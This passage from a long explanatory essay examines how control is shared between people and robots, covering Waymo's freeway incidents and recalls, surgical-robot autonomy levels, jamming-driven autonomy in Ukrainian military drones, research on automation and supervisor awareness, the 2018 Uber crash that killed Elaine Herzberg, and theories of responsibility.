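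The record is also too short to conclude much about deaths. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die in crashes, so the national average would produce about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even a record of no deaths could be partly luck. The 82% figure is more reliable than any claim about fatal crashes would be, because there have been many more injuries than deaths to compare.

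The crash record leaves out mistakes that don't end in a collision. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Mistakes on the freeways that autumn were also clearly missing from the crash record.

Waymo first offered freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones. Waymo made changes and began to restore the trips in late July, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San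 Francisco. Another car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo also recalled all 4,488 cars twice in one day, once over a problem with closed lanes and once because cars didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled to them. For now, Waymo is dealing with the closed-lane problem by keeping the cars off freeways.

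Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and the cars hit nothing, so the incidents don't worsen its crash record. But road workers in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out of it. Eleven incursions in less than six weeks suggest that the cars had a specific weakness, which wouldn't show up in an average over 270 million miles, probably driven mostly on slower roads. Waymo's cars may be much safer than human drivers overall and still be unsafe near freeway roadworks.

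More remote agents would probably not have prevented the incursions, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one doesn't send a request for help. Neither does the household robot that mistakes a vase for a cup. Extra agents can shorten a queue of requests, but only better software or a person who watches continuously can deal with mistakes the robot doesn't detect.

The freeway ban supports Mindell's view that people get involved again when robots meet surprises. Waymo still tests on freeways, but with specialists behind the wheel. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) also describes cars meeting new situations as Waymo expands to more cities. For paying customers, though, Waymo has reduced the area its cars serve rather than put drivers back in them, and the cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

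### Mindell's prediction about driverless cars

Mindell predicted in 2015 that the fully driverless car would not be the most successful model. If success means the number of cars in use, he has been right so far. Waymo has a few thousand vehicles, while Americans own hundreds of millions that need a driver. Many of those can steer within their lane while the driver supervises.

If success means a working service that people pay for, he looks wrong, at least in the cities where Waymo operates. He could reply that a car with a support centre isn't fully driverless, and Reimer also objects to calling it autonomous driving because of the people who support it. But those people answer questions, close doors and arrange tows. Nobody controls the car from moment to moment, as Armstrong did with the lunar lander. The passenger only chooses the destination, and the remote agent sees just a few seconds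 of the trip.

Robotaxis therefore count against the view that robots will mainly extend a person's skill, at least for driving in cities. The ratio of cars to agents supports the makers' view, while the flat rate of long stops supports the view that sharing will last. The companies already have data on how many minutes of human help each car receives per thousand miles, and publishing it would do a lot to settle which of these two views is right.

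### Delivery robots and drones

Fan-out also depends on what happens while a robot waits for help. Pavement delivery robots are small wheeled boxes that carry meals or groceries at about walking pace. If one can't determine whether it is safe to cross a road, it can usually wait on the pavement for several minutes. The food gets cold and a wheelchair user may have to get round the robot, but it seldom blocks an ambulance. A company can therefore assign many robots to each helper and let them wait longer at busy times. It can also let staff steer a stuck robot remotely, because a 300-millisecond delay in the connection matters less at walking pace than at 30 miles per hour.

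A delivery drone can't wait in the same way, since hovering drains its battery. Suppose one pilot oversees 20 drones, and each needs two minutes of attention a day. Under the formula, the pilot could oversee hundreds. But if a storm arrives and all 20 need their two minutes at once, each with ten minutes of battery left, the pilot can help only five in time. The other 15 must fly home or land safely on their own.

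So the drone needs more autonomy than the pavement robot in an emergency, even if it asks for help less often on an ordinary day. Robotaxis fall between the two, because they can stop but may block a road when they do. If waiting for help does little harm, companies can keep relying on people for a long time, which favours lasting shared control. One person can safely look after many robots in situations where waiting is dangerous only if the robots can manage without an answer, as their makers want them to.

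## How control is divided in surgery and in military drones

Surgeons still steer most of their robots by hand, while drone makers are working to automate the end of the flight, even though mistakes can kill people in both fields. A surgical robot can nearly always wait for its operator, who usually sits a few metres away and is connected to it by cable, but a military drone can lose its radio link in mid-flight, leaving its operator unable to control it.

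### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

A surgeon using a da Vinci robot looks into a console at a magnified three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient, and holds a controller in each hand. A computer repeatedly measures how each hand has moved, scales the movement down and filters out tremor. It then calculates the joint angles that will make the instrument's tip follow this adjusted movement, and motors move the joints. If the surgeon's hands end up in an awkward position, the surgeon can press a pedal to disconnect the controllers and move them back while the instruments stay still.

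Tremor is fairly easy to remove because a hand trembles around ten times a second, much faster than a surgeon deliberately moves it. Suppose a hand moves 30 millimetres with a tremor of 0.3 millimetres. If the computer scales movements down to a third, the instrument moves 10 millimetres with a tremor of 0.1 millimetres. A simple filter that begins to weaken movements at two cycles a second would then reduce the tremor to about 0.02 millimetres. It would also make the instrument lag behind the hand by about 0.08 seconds, which limits how heavily engineers can filter. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) places tremor reduction at the easy end of a spectrum of autonomous behaviours. The filter alters the hand's movements, but the surgeon still chooses where the instrument goes.

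Software can also restrict where a tool goes with a virtual fixture, a boundary or path that exists only in the computer. It works like a ruler, which guides a pencil that a person still has to move. For example, suppose a surgeon cutting bone in a knee pushes the tool at an angle to a boundary, so that it moves at 3 millimetres a second along the boundary and 4 towards it. Far from the boundary, the software leaves the movement unchanged. Over the last 2 millimetres, it reduces the speed towards the boundary in proportion to the distance left, so with 1 millimetre to go the tool approaches at 2 millimetres a second. At the boundary, the tool can go no further towards it, however hard the surgeon pushes, but still slides along it at 3 millimetres a second.

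This is shared autonomy with an unusual rule for dividing control. The robot does not control the tool's movement in open space, but at the boundary it has complete control over movement in one direction. The surgeon still starts every movement, and the tool stops when the surgeon does.

A virtual fixture is only as accurate as the computer's map of the patient. Bone keeps its shape, so a scan from last week is still accurate, and a tracking system can follow the leg if it shifts on the table. A gallbladder stretches when an instrument pulls on it and moves when the patient breathes, so the software would have to keep redrawing the fixture's boundary.

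### Three million operations a year

Surgeons performed about 3,153,000 procedures with da Vinci systems in 2025, 18% more than in 2024, according to preliminary results from Intuitive, the American company that makes them. The company expected growth of 13% to 15% in 2026, and Intuitive (2026) reported in July that growth was about 15% in the second quarter. The use of robots that extend a surgeon's skill is therefore still growing quickly, more than 30 years after the first one reached the American market.

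For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, counting older robots that gained new clearances in those years, and sorted the robots into five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
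|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little human help | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

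The three robots at Level 3 do narrow jobs. TSolution One mills bone for hip and knee replacements while the surgeon watches, another takes samples from the prostate, and the third extracts hair follicles for transplants. The counts cover types of robot rather than operations, so they understate how much surgery people steer by hand. The da Vinci, for example, counts as only one of the 42 robots at Level 1.

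*Surgery 4.0* rates bone-milling machines higher, at level 4 of a similar scale, and puts laser eye surgery at the same level. An eye surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence. Lee and colleagues probably left the lasers out because they were looking for electromechanical systems. By the definitions used here, both kinds of machine resemble the factory welding arm, because a person approves the movements in advance and the machine adds precision.

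Bone-milling robots also show that surgeons and regulators will let a machine do the cutting, apparently on the condition that a surgeon has approved the plan and the tissue will stay in its planned position. If law or professional pride were the main obstacle to autonomous surgery, these robots should have faced it too.

Approval rules could still become an obstacle at higher levels of autonomy. Makers got 44 of the 49 robots cleared by showing that each was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and only 19 had data from clinical testing. Lee and colleagues worry that a long series of small changes, each acceptable compared with the last, could get a very different machine onto the market without proper evidence. They also report speculation that robots at Levels 4 and 5 would need the FDA's strictest and most expensive form of approval. Such robots might also count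 as practising medicine, which is mostly a matter for medical societies rather than the FDA.

### Eight gallbladders

The best-known attempt to automate soft-tissue surgery used a da Vinci robot, so the same arms can extend a surgeon or work without one. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system from Johns Hopkins University and its partners that does the clipping and cutting in gallbladder removal. They tested it outside the animals' bodies on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen in training, and it succeeded on all eight.

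The system has two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first uses recent camera images to pick the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also determines whether something has gone wrong and, if so, issues a correction in words, such as "move the right arm to the right". The second network turns the step or correction into about two seconds of movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the team trained both networks on about 17 hours of recordings of people operating on 34 pig gallbladders.

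In some of those recordings, the operator began by deliberately missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers, then showed how to recover. This gave the robot examples that skilled operators seldom provide. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the trained robot recovering from its own mistakes. In one video, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and the first network redirects it to one. In others, the robot overshoots with a clip or fails to grab the gallbladder, then tries again.

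The robot completed all 17 steps on every gallbladder, and nobody corrected it or took over. It paused while people loaded new clips and swapped the cutter for the clip applier, which is normally a nurse's job. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. The researchers altered the instruments for that comparison so they wouldn't actually clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore covers their movements but not the quality of their surgery.

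Eight successes are encouraging, but a robot that fails on 30% of gallbladders would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding on eight in a row. Surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year in the United States, so even a 1% failure rate would affect 7,000 patients. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 consecutive operations without a failure.

### What separates these robots from patients

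The experiment left out much of the operation. A surgeon also has to peel the gallbladder off the liver, a step that Oh, Borgioli and colleagues automated separately in *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (2025). In their system, one arm stretches the gallbladder while the other cuts along the boundary the software finds. They too used pig organs outside the body. Such organs don't move with breathing, and nobody has to stop them bleeding.

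An earlier robot, STAR, sewed together the bowels of living pigs, as Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2021) reported in *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*. In tests outside the body, it was more consistent and accurate than expert surgeons. But STAR relied on a special camera and on markers that the surgical team placed on the tissue, whereas SRT-H used ordinary colour video. It is still an open question whether newer robots can do without those aids in a living body by learning from examples. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026) addresses this question for removing an appendix with two robotic arms. Its method learns from demonstrations that people gave with instruments rather than through a robot, which could make training data easier to collect.

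Moving from animals to people will require different evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of chest surgery for cancer, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. Researchers would have to show that the robot recognises when it can't handle a situation, and that a surgeon can take over before the patient is harmed. SRT-H's corrections are in plain words, which may help with the takeover because a surgeon could speak a correction in the same way. Spoken corrections don't help if a vessel starts bleeding and the surgeon has only seconds to act.

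Hospitals also have little financial reason to adopt autonomous robots quickly. As long as a surgeon has to stand by for each robot (a fan-out of one), the hospital pays for the same surgeon plus the robot. If a step takes ten minutes by hand, a robot that takes 41% longer occupies the surgeon for about fourteen. The hospital would save money only if one surgeon could supervise several operating theatres, but then two patients might need the surgeon at once.

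Automating the assistant's work saves labour sooner than automating the surgeon's, because the surgeon is busy anyway. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout soft-tissue operations in living bodies. The system was associated with a lower workload than human assistance and gave a better view. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests whether robots can follow the surgeon's thread during stitching and concludes that this kind of help is feasible. I expect robots to become autonomous agents in these supporting jobs well before they take over the cutting, because a badly aimed camera rarely injures anyone.

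Other engineers are extending the surgeon's reach instead. Surgeons at the University of California San Diego used remotely controlled humanoid robots to operate on large living animals, as New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* describes. In one operation, a robot and a human assistant removed a gallbladder, and in another, two humanoids worked together. A humanoid weighing 27 kilograms could fit in a small clinic that has no room for an 800-kilogram surgical robot. The operations took longer than usual, the robots needed recalibrating partway through, and delay on the connection remains a problem. If the connection failed, a surgeon in another city would lose control, as drone pilots often do.

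### Why jamming encourages autonomy

Most small military drones in Ukraine began as teleoperated machines. A pilot steers the drone by radio while watching video from its camera. An enemy can jam the radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and is most likely to do so near whatever it wants to protect. The pilot therefore tends to lose control towards the end of the flight, when steering matters most.

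Designers respond by automating that last part. A person chooses the target while the link still works, and software then tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the American research institute CSIS, describes Ukrainian companies developing such software as an add-on for many kinds of drone. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the same research, noted that the software also makes up for a pilot who is tired, frightened or poorly trained.

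An unreliable link lowers the standard that software has to meet. Suppose a remote operator finishes 80% of jobs when the link holds, but the link holds in only 40% of attempts. The operator then finishes 32% of jobs (0.8 × 0.4), so software that finishes 50% is an improvement, even though it is much worse than an operator with a working link. In an operating theatre the link almost never fails, so the software has to be about as good as the surgeon.

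This arithmetic leaves out the harm done by mistakes. A hand-steered drone that loses its link usually crashes and achieves nothing. One that steers itself after losing the link may follow the wrong vehicle, and the person who chose the target can no longer see the mistake or call the drone off. Such a drone is then an autonomous agent by the definition used here, though a person chose its goal. In every arrangement for fetching the cup, by contrast, someone could stop the robot.

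Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. *Eyewitness to war*, from GIS Reports, explains that both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so they need no radio signal. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale and has also turned to networks in which drones relay each other's signals. The cable keeps a person in control until the end of the flight, much as a cable did for the crew of Mindell's undersea robot Jason.

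### How much autonomy drones in Ukraine really have

Ukraine's government placed contracts for nearly two million drones in 2024. In the most careful count, from CSIS research, Kateryna Bondar could identify only about 10,000, around half of one percent, that definitely used AI guidance. She found that the vast majority still needed a person to steer them all the way. The 10,000 is a minimum, because other drones may have had guidance that the contracts didn't mention. Both figures count drones under contract, which may not all have flown.

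Autonomous guidance had clearly spread by 2026, but how far is uncertain. The newsletter Trench Art claims that small attack drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range ones in 2026. Research institutes also report a shift toward autonomy. Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* lists greater autonomy to avoid jamming among the reasons for Ukraine's recent gains. RSIS (2026), an international-studies school in Singapore, says that semi-autonomous guidance has made some strike drones much more resistant to jamming. Neither source gives the share of drones that steer themselves.

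*The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), from the Kyiv research centre KSE Institute, seems more cautious. It recommends guidance modules that keep drones working under jamming but describes AI as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". This may be consistent with the newsletter, because a drone can finish its flight alone after a person has chosen the target. Writers will call this human control or AI depending on whether they emphasise the choice of target or the steering.

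Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in these drones. Ifri (2026), a French institute, drew on soldiers, commanders and developers in Ukraine, who know the most about the drones but may also want to sell them, raise money or worry the enemy. RSIS cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics in May 2026, but such a list doesn't show how many drones missed or what the guidance software contributed to the hits. The Australian Army Research Centre considers the lessons that other countries have drawn from the war unstructured and fragmented. The evidence supports the claim that jamming has led both sides to look for ways around the radio link, but it is too weak to estimate how often software does the final steering.

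### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, the people who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war, and the weapons must perform reliably under realistic conditions.

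The policy does not require a person to approve each strike or steer each weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. A Pentagon official told reporters in 2023 that the policy does not ban any type of weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the wording recognises the value of human judgment, but criticised the department for keeping the ambiguities from 2012.

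American policy would classify a drone that pursues only a target chosen by its operator as semi-autonomous, like many guided missiles. Only weapons that can select targets themselves count as autonomous. The policy excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, so adding guidance software to a drone could bring it under the policy for the first time. These military categories depend on who selects the target, whereas the surgical levels depend mostly on who plans and carries out the movements.

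### Do the same causes predict other fields?

Surgery and drone warfare differ in at least five ways that could explain why one has kept people at the controls.

| Cause | Surgery | Drones in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A skilled surgeon, present throughout | A distant pilot, sometimes tired or poorly trained |
| Link | A cable in the same room | Usually radio, which the enemy tries to jam |
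| Cost of error | An injured patient | Often just a cheap drone, but a wrong target can mean civilian deaths |
| Approval | The regulator clears each device before sale | Armed forces can adopt new designs quickly |
| Competition | Hospitals can wait for better evidence | Each side has to keep up with the other's countermeasures |

Competition may be the hardest of these to resist. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines the Russian side of the race. Ukraine, for its part, has put AI guidance on the interceptors it uses against Russian jet drones. An army that waited for the kind of evidence the FDA may want for an autonomous surgical robot could lose ground in the meantime.

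But the two fields differ in all five ways at once, so we can't tell which cause matters most by comparing them. Comparisons within each field are more informative. Bone and gallbladder surgery have similar operators, links and regulators, and differ mainly in that bone holds still. Robots mill bone on patients but have clipped gallbladders only in the laboratory. Fibre-optic and radio drones fly for the same armies in the same war and differ mainly in their link, and pilots can keep steering the fibre-optic ones.

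These two conditions also fit delivery drones, which can't wait long for an answer, and warehouse picking robots, whose surroundings are arranged to suit them. They fit robotaxis less well. Roads are unpredictable and the connection usually works, which should favour keeping a person in control, but companies automated the driving anyway to avoid paying a remote driver for every car. Surgery doesn't offer that saving for now, because the surgeon has to be there whatever the robot does.

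For household robots, some of these causes favour human control and others favour autonomy. A towel, like a gallbladder, changes shape when a robot pulls on it, so folding laundry is hard to automate. But homes have no skilled operator on hand, and a badly folded towel hurts nobody. Companies can therefore let a household robot practise on customers' laundry even if it fails more often than a hospital would accept.

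## Whether a human supervisor is really in control, and who answers for harm

Most of the robots described so far have a person who can stop, correct or advise them. That person is in control only if they notice a problem in time and still know what to do about it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to weaken both abilities. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but much of her argument applies to people who oversee robots.

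### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge wrote that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave operators every task they can't think how to automate. In a mostly automated plant, operators therefore have little to do on an ordinary day but must handle the hardest cases.

Human supervisors are also out of practice by the time they have to take over. A skilled operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and handling that takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually,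 and that later operators wouldn't have that experience.

Anyone who takes over needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds can't do that.

Watching is difficult too. Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

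The computer may also decide faster than a person and take more into account. The supervisor then can't check each decision, only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The owner of a fast-moving humanoid such as Figure's faces much the same problem.

Waymo's remote agents avoid the half-hour limit because they answer requests instead of watching. But like the manual operators, they need to understand a situation before they act, and because they join each scene late, they have only seconds to do so instead of 15 minutes.

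For machines that are easy and cheap to stop, Bainbridge's simplest remedy is automatic shutdown. That would suit a laundry-folding robot, but not a drone in flight. For machines that can't simply stop, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because operators get so little practice at work.

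Robot companies could probably afford this training. At the prices used earlier, an operator who oversees forty robots costs 63 cents per robot per hour, which would rise to 71 cents if the operator spent one hour of every eight on a simulator. Deciding what to practise is harder, since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for such cases.

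### Experiments on people who take over

Psychologists have tested these ideas by automating part of a task, letting the automation fail and measuring how well people recover. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision. People stayed more aware of the situation when they kept more control while the program was working. After it failed, they took longer to decide in the conditions where they had been less aware.

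Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in 2014. For each one, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, ranked people's results, and calculated how well the two orders matched. A score of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell every time, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scored −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure.

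| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help until it failed, and then to make recovery worse. The workload result is weak and could be due to chance. The scores also measure how consistently results changed, not by how much, so a score of −0.34 could mean people were one second slower or thirty.

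The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only helped people understand a situation with automation that also chose or suggested an action. The scores were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, although the second figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments. The cup-fetching robot would be the first kind if it outlined every cup on the owner's screen. It would be the second kind if it proposed one to pick up, even though a robot that waits for approval isn't yet an autonomous agent. Asking the owner to approve each step may therefore preserve their authority without keeping them ready to take over.

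Some experiments didn't fit the pattern. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people and found that awareness tended to rise with automation. Two of the 18 experiments used simulated drones, in one case several at once, so they come closest to one person looking after many robots. Neither found that automation reduced awareness. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm, and what appears to be an early version of their results does fit the pattern. With each increase in automation, people did better in routine work and found it easier, but were less aware of what was happening.

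The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose the studies reasonably, but their doubts about using artificial tasks to predict complex work apply here too. Findings on partly automated cars are also mixed overall, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. They note that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on.

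The evidence is good enough to expect that supervisors will often recover badly when automation fails, but not to calculate how many robots one person can safely watch. Most of it comes from experiments on people who were already following the task. A remote agent has not been following it, and so may find recovery harder than these experiments suggest.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The timeline below comes from the federal investigators' report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

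| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes | Still looking down |
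| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control as she takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements and treated her as a new object. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during this delay, and the software didn't warn Vasquez. By the end of that second, the hardest braking the software could use wouldn't have prevented the collision, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

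Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show played, according to Fox News. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

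But Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and the investigators called her long distraction a typical effect of reliable automation. They found that Uber had done little to prevent it. In autumn 2017, the company cut the crew from two people per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the supervisors' occasional checks caught 18 operators using phones against the rules, and nine were dismissed. Uber therefore had good reason to think that operators weren't always watching the road.

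Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

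The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing, possibly affected by drugs. The board investigates causes and doesn't assign legal blame.

Prosecutors sought to hold the backup driver, Vasquez, criminally responsible, but not Uber. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Meyer, 2019). In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber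 pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Vasquez wouldn't have needed to if she had been watching. But Uber's safety plan depended on her watching, and its software gave her only a fifth of a second's warning when she wasn't.

Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, put two people in each car again and limited the speed to 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Vasquez could have prevented Herzberg's death by doing her job, but only Uber could have made the car safe even when its operator wasn't paying attention.

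### Blame on the wrong person, or on nobody

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the automation shut off.

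Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had enough control to prevent the crash, and she ignored a rule she knew. But prosecutors charged only her, although investigators found failures throughout the company. A remote agent with ten seconds to interpret a blurry picture could fit Elish's term much better, because even a conscientious agent might misread it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had the opposite worry in 2004, that nobody may deserve the blame. His argument runs roughly like this:

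1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and influence its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns while it operates can change the rules it follows.
3. Its maker and its user may then be unable to predict or influence what it does.
4. Holding either of them responsible would be unfair, which leaves a "responsibility gap".

Suppose a household robot learns from its owner's corrections that speed matters, and then pushes a vase aside to reach a cup. The manufacturer never programmed that movement, and the owner didn't ask for it. Matthias would say that neither had enough control to be responsible.

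The main question is whether responsibility requires predicting the particular act. We often hold people responsible for a kind of risk even if they couldn't foresee the exact harm. A dog's owner doesn't know whom the dog will bite or when, but knows that dogs bite. Similarly, a company selling a robot that keeps learning can foresee that the robot will sometimes learn the wrong thing, and can limit the force of its arm or retest it after each update. Matthias's argument is strongest where a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected, which is probably much rarer than an unexpected movement.

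Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that self-driving cars exercise a kind of agency, but under human supervision. He treats the person and the machine as partners, with the person in the senior role, much as an adult remains responsible when working with a child. To find who is responsible, he suggests looking at who sets the machine's goals, who can stop it, and who monitors and updates it. A driver who has to supervise the car carries much of the responsibility, but the responsibility moves to the company if the car is driverless and the company monitors and updates it.

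Nyholm's answer fits the company better than the person in the seat. Bainbridge gives reason to doubt that a supervisor can monitor a reliable machine for hours, so being able to press a stop button doesn't by itself make someone the senior partner. Engineers who study a fleet's mistakes over months have more time and information, and they can change how every car behaves. In Tempe, Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay and the rule that discarded Herzberg's movements. The car hadn't learned either of these, so the case doesn't illustrate Matthias's gap, and several people were responsible even though the law punished only one.

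### When a remote helper gives the wrong answer

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test in 2018 that doesn't depend on anyone holding the controls. In their account, people have meaningful control over an autonomous system if it meets two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
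- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating it understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A driverless car might stop behind a school bus and send a remote helper a request to confirm whether it can pass. If the helper looks at the camera images for a few seconds, misses the bus's stop sign and answers yes, the car drives past. A Waymo car passed a school bus after a similar error.

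The arrangement fails the tracking condition here because neither the helper nor the car responded to the reason to wait, which is that a child might step out from in front of the bus. The failure belongs to the whole system, because the car's software could have refused to pass any stopped school bus, whatever the helper answered. If the car had detected a child and rejected the advice, the system would have met the condition despite the helper's mistake.

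The helper may be a poor candidate for meeting the tracing condition, despite being an obvious one. They may know that bad advice can hurt someone without knowing how far the car relies on their answer or which signals its software tends to miss. The managers who decided what helpers see, how quickly they should reply and which answers the car may reject are better placed to understand this. If the company has already had similar incidents, those managers can hardly deny knowing about the risk. But if each manager knows only part of how the arrangement works, perhaps nobody meets the condition. In that case, the company has put a car on the road without meaningful human control, even though people helped it throughout the day.

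One objection to this test is that both conditions are matters of degree, and the philosophers don't set a threshold. A car may respond to cyclists nearly every time but to school buses less often, and a manager may understand only most of the system. The test can help find the weak part of an arrangement, such as a missing rule about buses, but a court would need a more definite standard to divide the blame.

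### How the law assigns the roles

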